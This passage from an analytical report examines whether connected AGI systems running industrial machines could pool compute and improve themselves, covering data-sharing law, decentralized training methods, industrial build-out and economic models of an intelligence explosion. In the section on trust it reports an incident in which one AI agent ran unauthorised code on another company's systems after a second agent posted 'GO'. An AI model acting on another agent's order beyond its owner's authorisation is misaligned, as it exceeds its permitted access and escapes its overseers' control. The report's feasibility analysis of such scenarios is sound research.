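Competition restricts data sharing between companies even more. Temperatures, pressures and flow rates can reveal how much a plant produces and how. CISA and its partners warn that a model trained on such readings may retain them long after the plant would have deleted them. They advise owners to state in contracts whether suppliers may use the data for training. A chipmaker has little reason to allow a model to train on its process data if a competitor uses the same model.

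### A right to data but not to control

The European Union has made part of this exchange compulsory. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers connected products from cars to industrial machines. A company that buys or leases such a machine has the right to the data the machine produces. It can also require whoever holds the data, usually the manufacturer, to pass them to another company of its choice. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must make their data easily accessible from the start.

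The Act removes one obstacle to a network that learns from machines. Before it, a manufacturer could often keep a factory's data to itself even when the factory's operator wanted to share them. The decision now lies mostly with the machine's user, but a network would still need each user's agreement. The recipient may use the data only for purposes the user has agreed to, so permission to predict breakdowns doesn't include permission to train a general model.

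Other limits in the Act affect the scenario more directly. Nobody may use the data to develop a product that competes with the machine that produced it, which would stop a network from studying a firm's robots to build better ones. Manufacturers can demand protection for trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse to hand them over. The largest online platforms can't receive data under this right. The Act covers only data, so it gives no one the right to send commands to a machine.

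### AI systems that advise and AI systems that command

Some owners already let AI control industrial equipment. In 2016, an AI system from DeepMind recommended cooling settings to the operators of Google's data centres. By 2018, Google was letting the system apply the settings itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, and a local control system checked them against the operators' limits before applying them. In early 2022, the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR had a learning program run a distillation column, which separates liquids, for 35 days. CISA and its partners describe small models inside controllers that balance loads or keep a process in a safe state.

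Some owners let these systems command machines. But each system does one narrow job and is not a general agent that could decide to try something else. Its owner can measure the benefit and switch back to the old controls.

Most newer systems that use language models only advise. IoT Analytics reports that in 2024 and 2025 suppliers added them to operators' screens, data platforms and engineering tools, where they respond when a person asks. Similarly, in CISA's example of predictive maintenance, a model with read-only access recommends when to stop a machine for repair, and people decide whether to stop it.

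The most ambitious example from 2025 comes from the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, which, according to IoT Analytics, deploys agents that autonomously monitor and maintain 30,000 industrial assets. This example is harder to classify because IoT Analytics doesn't specify whether "maintain" means that the agents order parts and schedule repairs or that they change how the machines run. Either way, the agents work for one company's customers under that company's rules. IoT Analytics judged that most industrial agents were still at an early stage, based on what it saw at two large trade fairs in 2025.

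### What a message standard leaves out

A common message standard would not be enough to remove the remaining obstacles, because it mainly specifies how to package and deliver data. In the pump example, Modbus delivers the number 1000, but the receiver has to know from another source that the value is in tenths of a degree. In the plant next door, the same memory location may hold a pressure. OPC UA can attach units and descriptions, and industry groups have agreed on shared vocabularies for some types of machine. A capable AI system could also work out much of the meaning from manuals and from how readings change together, so this obstacle will probably shrink as models improve.

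Trust is a harder problem because encryption can prove which device sent a message, but not that its sensor works or that its owner has good intentions. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, one agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on another company's systems, and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. The agents understood each other, but the first misjudged who had the right to give the order.

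Only the owner can give an agent the right to operate a machine. No protocol can grant it, including the standards that let AI agents find tools and pass each other tasks. An agent can use these standards to learn that a valve exists and how to open it, but someone still has to decide whether it may. IoT Analytics expects companies to need permissions for each kind of action, rather than for each user, and a record that lets them trace and reverse every automated change. A manager can set these rules within one company, but a chip plant and a power company also need a contract that specifies who pays when an agent's decision ruins a night's production.

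### The commercial pressure to connect

Owners may accept these costs if connected machines earn them enough money, and the number of connections keeps growing. IoT Analytics counted 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025, 13 per cent more than a year earlier. Companies accounted for 45 per cent of them, or about 9.5 billion, and spending on such business systems reached 324 billion dollars. *State of IoT 2025* (IoT Business News, 2025) gives the firm's forecast of 39 billion devices in 2030. IoT Analytics sells research to companies in this market, so it has some reason to be optimistic, but its 2018 forecast for 2025 was only about 2 per cent too high.

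These totals are still a poor measure of connected machines in factories. Another research firm, Transforma Insights, expects the largest groups of devices in 2035 to include electronic shelf labels, televisions and smart speakers. Most connected devices also have almost no intelligence of their own. IoT Analytics estimates that less than 1 per cent of them, or fewer than 211 million, contain a dedicated AI chip.

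The figures for individual manufacturers are more relevant. Caterpillar had more than 1.5 million connected machines in 2024, and General Motors had more than 16 million connected vehicles in 2021. With its customers' consent, a manufacturer on that scale could train a model on more kinds of wear and failure than will occur in any single factory. If industrial machines contribute to a network's intelligence, the data will probably come from a few such fleets rather than from billions of devices that all exchange data with one another.

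Suppliers are also trying to move from agents that give advice to agents that control machines. Siemens has committed more than a billion euros to a common data system for its industrial agents. IoT Analytics expects that an operator will eventually tell an agent to increase a plant's output, rather than ask for a faster conveyor belt, and let the agent choose the settings. The process automation head of ABB, another large supplier, expects this shift to mean far fewer people in dangerous and remote places, which is a strong reason to give agents this control even where the savings are modest.

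But this pressure mostly opens links between an owner's machines and that owner's software, or between a machine and its manufacturer. The scenario also requires links between separate companies, where the incentives are different. Power companies already pay large factories to reduce their demand when electricity is scarce. The power company sends a request, the factory uses less, and a meter confirms it. This works because both sides gain and neither has to reveal how its plant works. AGI systems could arrange many more deals of this kind, and much faster, but the network would learn very little from them because the companies share so little information.

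## Measurements of the compute and connections such a network would need

Owners who connect their machines also connect the processors inside them. These processors could together train and run AGI systems only if they were fast enough and could exchange data quickly enough.

### A billion devices and one data centre

Suppose a billion industrial devices each have a billion FLOP per second to spare. That is generous for an electricity meter and stingy for an industrial computer. Together the devices provide 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Training a model like xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the devices would need

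5 × 10²⁶ / 10¹⁸ = 5 × 10⁸ seconds

or about 16 years, even if they lost no time to communication.

A data centre might have 200,000 chips similar to NVIDIA's H100, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40 per cent of that peak. The data centre would then provide 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and finish the same training run in about 72 days. The billion devices provide only as much computing power as 2,500 of its chips.

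The data-centre figures are modest compared with those in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. At the end of 2025, the largest data centres held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and the world's stock of AI chips came to about 15.7 million. Epoch AI puts a leading site's speed at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second when it trains with less precise, 8-bit numbers. At that speed, the site could complete the run in 19 days.

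The figure for the devices is much less certain. If 211 million devices, IoT Analytics' upper limit for those with a dedicated AI chip, each had 10¹² FLOP per second to spare, they would together provide 2 × 10²⁰ and could in theory finish in 27 days. Changing one assumption cuts the estimate from 16 years to less than a month, so the total alone isn't enough to determine whether devices could do the work.

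Memory is a firmer limit. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which store the parameter and the values used to update it. A model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes. If each device has 8 gigabytes free, 2,000 devices have to share one copy of the model and exchange intermediate results throughout every training step, while also doing their regular work, such as steering cars or inspecting production lines.

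### Why connections matter as much as totals

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group processes a share of a batch of text and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change every parameter. The groups average their gradients, make the same change to every copy and start on the next batch. No group can continue until the average arrives.

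One such update for a trillion parameters at 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second link would take about 44 hours, while two H100s in the same server could exchange it in about four seconds. The exchange has to happen after every batch, and a large model trains on hundreds of thousands of batches. Epoch AI calculated that for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, trained over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

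A large system is also fragile if every chip has to wait for all the others. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated chips that each fail once a year on average. With 2.4 million chips, one fails every 13 seconds. If every failure stops the whole run, the chips do useful work only 18 per cent of the time. Software that continues without the failed chips raises this to 40 per cent. Dividing the chips into 16 groups that don't wait for one another raises it to 86 per cent.

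Data movement can also limit training inside data centres, though the problem is milder there. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this limit begins to apply beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Processing more text between model updates might raise it. A network of factories on business broadband would have much slower connections, so it would need a training method that uses far less communication.

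### How low-communication training works

Researchers have found one. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model, with parameters θ.
2. Each site m trains its copy alone for H steps on its own share of the data, and ends with parameters θₘ.
3. Each site calculates how far its copy has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
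4. The sites exchange these differences and average them over all M sites: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M)/M.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the shared model. It also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which works better than plain averaging.

The sites communicate once every H steps instead of after every step, which cuts total traffic by a factor of H. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

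But the copies drift apart while they train alone, and the loss can be larger. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports experiments with eight workers on links of 100 megabits per second. Their chips spent 36 per cent of the time computing when they exchanged updates every 100 steps, and 74 per cent when they exchanged them every 500 steps, but the model's perplexity rose from 18.7 to 22.7 with the longer interval. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

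Sites can also send smaller updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to give its position. This shrank a block from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a factor of 146. The software saved what it left out and added most of it to the next update, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

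This compression cuts the upload for the trillion-parameter model from 44 hours to about 36 minutes. With 30 training steps between exchanges, as in *Covenant-72B*, the upload averages about 73 seconds per step. Every site also has to download the other sites' updates, which takes longer as more sites join.

A third technique hides the remaining delay. The sites divide the model into fragments and exchange one at a time while training continues on the rest. Douillard and colleagues also removed the need for sites to wait for each other. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends back the result. A site that breaks down rejoins later with a fresh copy. In one test, two generations of Google's chips trained a model together. The slowest site was about 18 per cent behind the fastest, even before the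 researchers added further variation. When sites had to wait for each other, the chips were busy 84 per cent of the time. The new method kept all the chips busy and produced a model of about the same quality.

The gains come at a price that grows with the number of sites. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how DiLoCo performs at different sizes. From their results, Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight costs as much quality as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further factor of eight cost the same, M sites would need

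1.5^(log₈ M)

times as much compute as one site. For 10,000 sites that is about 6, as Epoch AI notes. For a billion devices it is about 57, which would turn the 16 years of the first example into roughly 900. Nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that size, but it suggests that a few large sites are much better than many small ones.

### The largest runs over the internet

Covenant-72B is the largest model trained by separate participants that has completed a full training run and has published test results. It has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips could join. About 17 participants contributed to each round on average, and at least 70 contributed at some point. Since they didn't have to trust one another, software scored each update by how much it reduced the model's error on sample data, and rejected updates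 that looked harmful or copied. A network of rival companies would need similar checks.

Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing per round followed by 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing about 94.5 per cent of the time. They also give limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, which are hard to reconcile with 70 seconds of communication. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload at that speed, and downloading 19 others would take another ten minutes. The actual links were probably faster, or the limits applied to each chip. At the stated speeds, the chips would have been computing about 60 per cent of the time, which is still high for ordinary internet connections.

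The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but did worse than Llama 2 on several tests of common sense. Llama 2 came out in 2023 and was trained on nearly twice as much text. The method can therefore produce a sound model, but this one was years behind the best models when it was released.

Some other projects have trained larger models for a short time, or smaller ones on cheaper hardware. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a model with 100 billion parameters that the company Macrocosmos split across single chips in five American data centres. Another company, Pluralis, is training a model with help from volunteers, but a snapshot from May 2026 showed Pluralis itself supplying 92 per cent of the computing power.

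| Run | Parameters | Training text | Hardware | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s in total | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | About 17 sites, each with at least eight B200s | Computing 94.5% of the time, as reported |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 48 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip | About 65% of data-centre speed while training |
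| Pluralis-8B | 8 billion | Unfinished in May 2026 | Company and volunteer chips | 20.5% of peak speed, against 40% in a data centre |

Orion-100B was meant to test the system, not to produce a useful model. Macrocosmos stopped it after about two days to save money. At its speed of about 9,000 tokens per second, training on a trillion tokens would have taken three and a half years. 0G Labs (2026) claims a larger run, with 107 billion parameters, from July 2025. Its press release also promised to train the model again in public, which would let outsiders judge the second attempt better than the first. Pluralis trained a smaller model, with 7.5 billion parameters, on more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips, and its *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter systems test from September 2026 that covered 62.4 billion tokens.

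By a common rule, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. Covenant-72B therefore took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute for Grok 4. Epoch AI put the speed of the network that trained it at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, almost the same as that of the billion imaginary devices. The settings that Lidin and colleagues published imply a speed of only about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second during the run, so Epoch AI's figure may be the chips' capacity rather than the speed they reached.

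The compute used to train models over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest training runs overall. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the small companies behind it can get enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project, the protein simulation folding@home, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, 100 days would provide enough compute to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin mining equipment, worth about 30 billion dollars, suggests that a network could grow much larger if people had a financial reason to contribute. Factory owners might respond to payment too, though they would probably earn more by renting space to a data centre than by lending out their controllers.

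### Running finished models over slow links

Training demands more of the connections than running a finished model does. A finished model has to be sent to each site only once, so the 44-hour transfer is a minor inconvenience. After that, AGI systems running at a chip plant and a power grid can exchange text. A 1,000-word message is about 6 kilobytes and takes less than a thousandth of a second to transmit over a 100-megabit-per-second link, not counting the time the signal takes to travel.

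A model too large for one site can run across several. Each site holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next, so the parameters don't have to be sent. *Covenant-72B*'s model represents each token by 8,192 numbers, which at 16 bits each take 1.3 milliseconds to send at 100 megabits per second. The delay caused by distance matters more than the amount of data. If a token passes through ten sites and each handover takes 20 milliseconds, the model produces at most five tokens per second for one user. *Compute, Not the Wire* (2026) describes such a system built from consumer graphics chips, and according to its title, the chips rather than the network are the limit.

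Reinforcement learning involves both running a model and training it. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. Most of the compute goes to the attempts, which can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old. In INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines across the internet made attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, the machines that made the attempts used four times as much compute as those that did the training.

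This arrangement would suit the industrial scenario quite well. AGI systems at a thousand plants could try to solve local problems, send back a few pages on what worked, and receive an improved model every week or so. The heavy exchange of parameters would stay inside one data centre. But the network would then improve through a central training programme that someone has to run, rather than through conversation between its members.

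### AGI systems in data centres

The scenario could do without computing power from devices such as thermostats. The AGI systems would run on fast chips in data centres, and the industrial machines would supply data and carry out physical work. This is by far the most plausible version, because nobody runs today's large models on valve controllers.

It also removes most of the difficulty with connections. A factory with 10,000 sensors, each sending 1,000 two-byte readings a second, produces 160 megabits of data per second, which a good business line can carry.

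Links between data centres are far better than links between homes. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 of its chips in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart and reports over 96 per cent of the speed it achieved in a single one. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the same method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. In real experiments, models trained this way averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 per cent for conventionally trained ones. The published tests used fairly small models, so they don't yet show that the method performs as well as conventional training at the largest scale.

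Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a much larger run, in which a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart use 10 gigawatts in total and reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4, in about 100 days. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, because one site is simpler to operate.

The chips for a run of that size already exist. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents could do the computing for Grok 4 in 22 hours, and for the larger run in about three months. If one AGI system needed eight such chips, they could run almost two million systems at once. So there is probably enough compute for a network of human-level AGI systems, but nobody knows how much superintelligence would need. A few companies own most of these chips and use them for their own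 models and customers.

If the intelligence runs in data centres, however, connecting more machines does not add to the network's processing capacity. The strong reading holds only if existing data centres have enough capacity and their owners let the network use them. If the network needs many more chips than those data centres contain, it has to build them, and its control of factories could then matter.

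### How fast a network that runs industry could add compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and investment in AI compute about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Together, these rates multiply the compute companies buy by 3.75 a year, doubling it roughly every six months. But much of that growth comes from moving money, electricity and factory space away from other uses. Ten more years of 2.5-fold growth would multiply spending by about 9,500, which no economy could pay for at its present size. If spending stayed flat, the compute companies buy would grow only 1.5-fold a year and double about every 20 months.

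To keep up the present pace for long, a network would therefore have to expand industry. Chip plants take years to build. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began building its first large plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Once a modern plant is running, it takes about three months or more to turn a wafer into finished chips.

Demand for computer memory has grown faster than the capacity of the plants that make it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make nearly all of the world's working memory, moved much of their production to the fast memory that AI chips need, and by 2026 ordinary memory was scarce and expensive. Micron warned in December 2025 that supply would stay tight beyond 2026. It had broken ground on a new plant in Idaho in 2022 and expected the first wafers in mid-2027. An AGI system could have helped existing plants waste fewer wafers,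 but it could not have replaced the output of plants that were not started in time.

Electricity was also in short supply in 2026. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, so ten times today's 15.7 million would need some 220 gigawatts, nearly half the average electricity consumption of the United States. Newer chips do more computation per watt, which would reduce the figure. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency put the time to build a new transmission line in advanced economies at four to eight years. Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site. In 2024 xAI set up its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days, partly by using an existing factory building and mobile gas turbines. Building that quickly depends on whether turbines, chips and an empty building are available to buy.

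AGI systems could shorten such projects, because much of the time goes into design, permits, contracts and waiting for decisions. If these take up half of a four-year project and AI eliminates them, the project still takes two years. Robots that work at night could shorten the rest, but building them would also take time.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is the best-known attempt to estimate how far this could go. It describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, minute by minute if necessary, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and fully automated factories build more robots and factories. They estimate that such a system could copy itself about once a year with present-day physical technology. Finally, machines built at the scale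 of molecules might double in number in days or weeks, as some living organisms do.

The estimate for robot factories is bold but not absurd. American factories built about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling output every year on average. They did this by converting car plants, hiring people who had never worked in factories and taking materials from civilian industry. This was a rapid shift of resources, much like today's investment in AI. Robot factories would have to keep doubling even after they had used up the resources they could take from elsewhere.

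The tenfold gain from better instructions is harder to believe. Good advice can greatly improve a poorly run workshop, but it won't double the output of a smelter that already runs day and night. The last stage depends on technology that doesn't exist, and a network would have to develop it through slow physical experiments.

Chip production is also unlikely to double every year. Many firms can make the motors, metal and fairly ordinary electronics that robots need, but the most advanced chips require lithography machines from a single company, ASML, and each machine contains parts from thousands of suppliers. Suppose everything else a data centre needs doubles every year, while the supply of these machines doubles every three. After three years there is enough steel, power and labour for eight times as many data centres, but only enough new chips for twice as many. A superintelligence might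 quickly redesign the machines or find a way to do without them, but there is no guarantee that the network could do this as quickly before it becomes superintelligent.

Even if the whole supply chain doubled its output every year while chips improved by a factor of 1.5, new compute would only triple each year, compared with growth of 3.75 times at the recent pace. For the first several years, Forethought's robot factories would therefore mainly sustain the present boom after the money for it would otherwise have run out, rather than speed it up. Over a decade their effect would be enormous, since ten doublings multiply output by about a thousand.

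Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. A chip plant takes three years or more to build, and after three years of this trend, the chips already in use would do the work of about 27 times as many. A network of AGI systems would therefore gain capability sooner by improving its own code than by building factories, provided that extra research effort can make up for scarce compute.

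## Economic models of recursive self-improvement and compute bottlenecks

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that once machines could design better machines than people can, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Economists who have since modelled the process are less certain. AI systems that improve their own software will keep speeding up only if improvements don't become harder to find too quickly and a shortage of compute for experiments doesn't hold them back. The second condition matters especially for a network formed only by letting AGI systems communicate, because linking them adds no chips.

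### Which kinds of self-improvement a network could drive

Genewein and colleagues compare their three channels of self-improvement to the ways humans became more capable. Better designs work like genes, because they determine how much a system can achieve with its data and compute. Proofs and tools work like culture. Specialisation works like cooperation, which let Einstein develop general relativity instead of growing his own food. Human genes change slowly, so recent gains in human capability came mostly from culture and cooperation. Developers can rewrite an AI system's code quickly, so better designs may matter much more for AI.

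A network of AGI systems in factories could most easily improve through the cultural channel, by sharing programs and ideas. If a chip plant's system writes a program that detects failing pumps, a power company's system can use it the same day without retraining. The systems can also share ideas for a better model, but someone still has to train that model on a large cluster of chips.

Specialisation is closest to the strong reading, but one round of it isn't enough. If specialists cut the compute needed for a network's work by 20 per cent, the network can do 25 per cent more work on the same chips. The process continues only if the larger network finds new ways to specialise. Teams in the experiments gained on tasks that split easily, but none of those gains led to further gains.

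### When improvement speeds itself up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of software, which doubles when a system needs half as much compute to reach the same ability. It rises at the speed

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research input, meaning all the work that goes into finding improvements. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much parallel work helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes", a term that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also uses. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, a research team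 of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, the percentage falls as the software gets better.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = R^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises, and companies have to keep hiring to maintain the pace. But if AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β (λ/β > 1).

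The table shows how much this ratio matters if the first doubling of A takes a year. The values of λ and β are only examples.

| λ | β | λ/β | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 42 months | 20 years |

With a ratio of 1.5, the doubling times shorten so quickly that A becomes infinite after about 7.7 years. No real system can do that, and Genewein and colleagues expect that various frictions would normally slow growth long before then. With a ratio below 1, progress slows but continues. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, which would be a large improvement even over 20 years. Nobody knows how much improvement superintelligence requires, so it is unclear whether a slowing process would reach it.

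### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can estimate λ/β from past progress. If software improves at a steady rate, R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software and research input have each roughly tripled every year. The number of staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If both software and research input triple, λ/β is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

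Other estimates of software progress give very different results. The table applies the same formula to figures that Cunningham and colleagues and Genewein and colleagues cite, on the assumption that research input triples every year. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of a model's training.

| What the estimate covers | Software improvement per year | λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
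| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the figure behind the ratio of 1 | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Modern models across many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Research input is just as uncertain. If it only doubled each year while software improved threefold, the ratio would be about 1.6. Forethought puts the chance that software improvement alone can sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent, which seems reasonable because the central estimate is so close to the boundary.

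The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from computer chips. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors that keeping chips improving at the pace of Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that AI could supply the extra researchers much faster than universities can. A company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, which counts both better software and more hardware, the same increase would take a little over a year. But this reply leaves out the experiments that the extra researchers would need to run.

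The figure of 18 is also consistent with very high returns to chip research, even though ideas for better chips became harder to find. The compute that a dollar buys grew about 1.5-fold a year, or about 11-million-fold over 40 years. If research input rose 18-fold in the same period, λ/β was ln(1.5^40) / ln 18, or about 5.6. This calculation is rough, since chipmakers also spent more and more on factories and equipment. High returns may help explain why Forethought gives better odds, about 65 per cent, that improvements in chip technology alone can sustain acceleration. However, new designs speed up research only after a plant has made the chips, so this loop is much slower than software improvement.

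### When compute is scarce

The basic model combines thinking and experiments in the single quantity R. To separate them, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics. If both inputs have equal weight, it is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, both measured relative to their starting levels. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. Labour can replace some compute, for instance when a researcher thinks of a small experiment that answers the same question as a large one. If σ is 0, labour can't replace compute at all.

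Suppose compute stays at K = 1 while the number of AI researchers grows without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero. What remains is

R = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

For σ = 0.5 this limit is 2, and for σ = 0.8 it is 2⁴ = 16. If σ is 1 or higher, there is no limit.

| Elasticity σ | R with 10 times the researchers | R with 1,000 times the researchers | R with a million times the researchers | Limit |
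|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14.1 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | About 320,000 | None |

The limits depend on the equal weights. If compute had a weight of one third instead of one half, the limits would be 3 and 81.

Even a limited increase in research input could produce a burst of progress. Suppose λ/β is 1, and AI suddenly raises research input 16-fold. Progress speeds up, but ideas become harder to find as software improves, and the pace is back to its starting level once software has improved 16-fold. At a normal rate of threefold a year, that improvement would have taken two and a half years. If the increase in research input is limited to twofold, the burst delivers less than eight months' worth of normal progress. Progress then falls below its starting pace if nobody adds compute.

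Limited substitution therefore changes the condition for an explosion. If σ is above 1, λ/β must still exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, it must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

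### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in this period. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have bought much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu tested this with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

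The baseline analysis estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute at 2.58, which means they substitute for each other very well. A second analysis gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

The two results differ because the second analysis counts experiments close to the size of the largest models, rather than raw compute. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even though compute became cheaper. A company that bought a hundred times as much compute may only have kept its number of large experiments constant. This company appears to have replaced people with compute in the baseline analysis, but in the second it appears to have needed to spend more to keep its researchers supplied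 with experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both analyses with different years, companies and prices. The second analysis never gave a result clearly above zero. The baseline results stayed between 1.5 and 2.8, except for a result of 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below the critical value of 1, while the others are above it. With equal weights, it would limit the increase in research input to about 325-fold, which might be enough for a very large burst of progress but not for an explosion.

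The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other training. That would make research compute about nine times as large as training compute. A constant error in this ratio would matter little, but a ratio that changed over the years could badly distort the second result.

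Many experiments may not need to be large. If a test using a thousandth of the compute reliably predicts the full-size result, researchers can run a thousand such tests with the compute of one full-size experiment. AI systems that made these predictions better than human researchers could avoid much of the compute bottleneck.

Some software improvements work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of software, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it further has no effect until T also rises. Software improvements may have favoured large models because developers kept building larger ones. A network that couldn't expand its compute would have more reason to look for improvements that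 work at a fixed size, but nobody knows how many there are.

People can also be the scarce input. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better technology lets each chip do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If people still have to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to a factor of five. The paper leaves out compute for experiments, so its results describe when AI can replace human researchers, but not when a shortage of chips would stop the research.

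### Feedback through industry and investment

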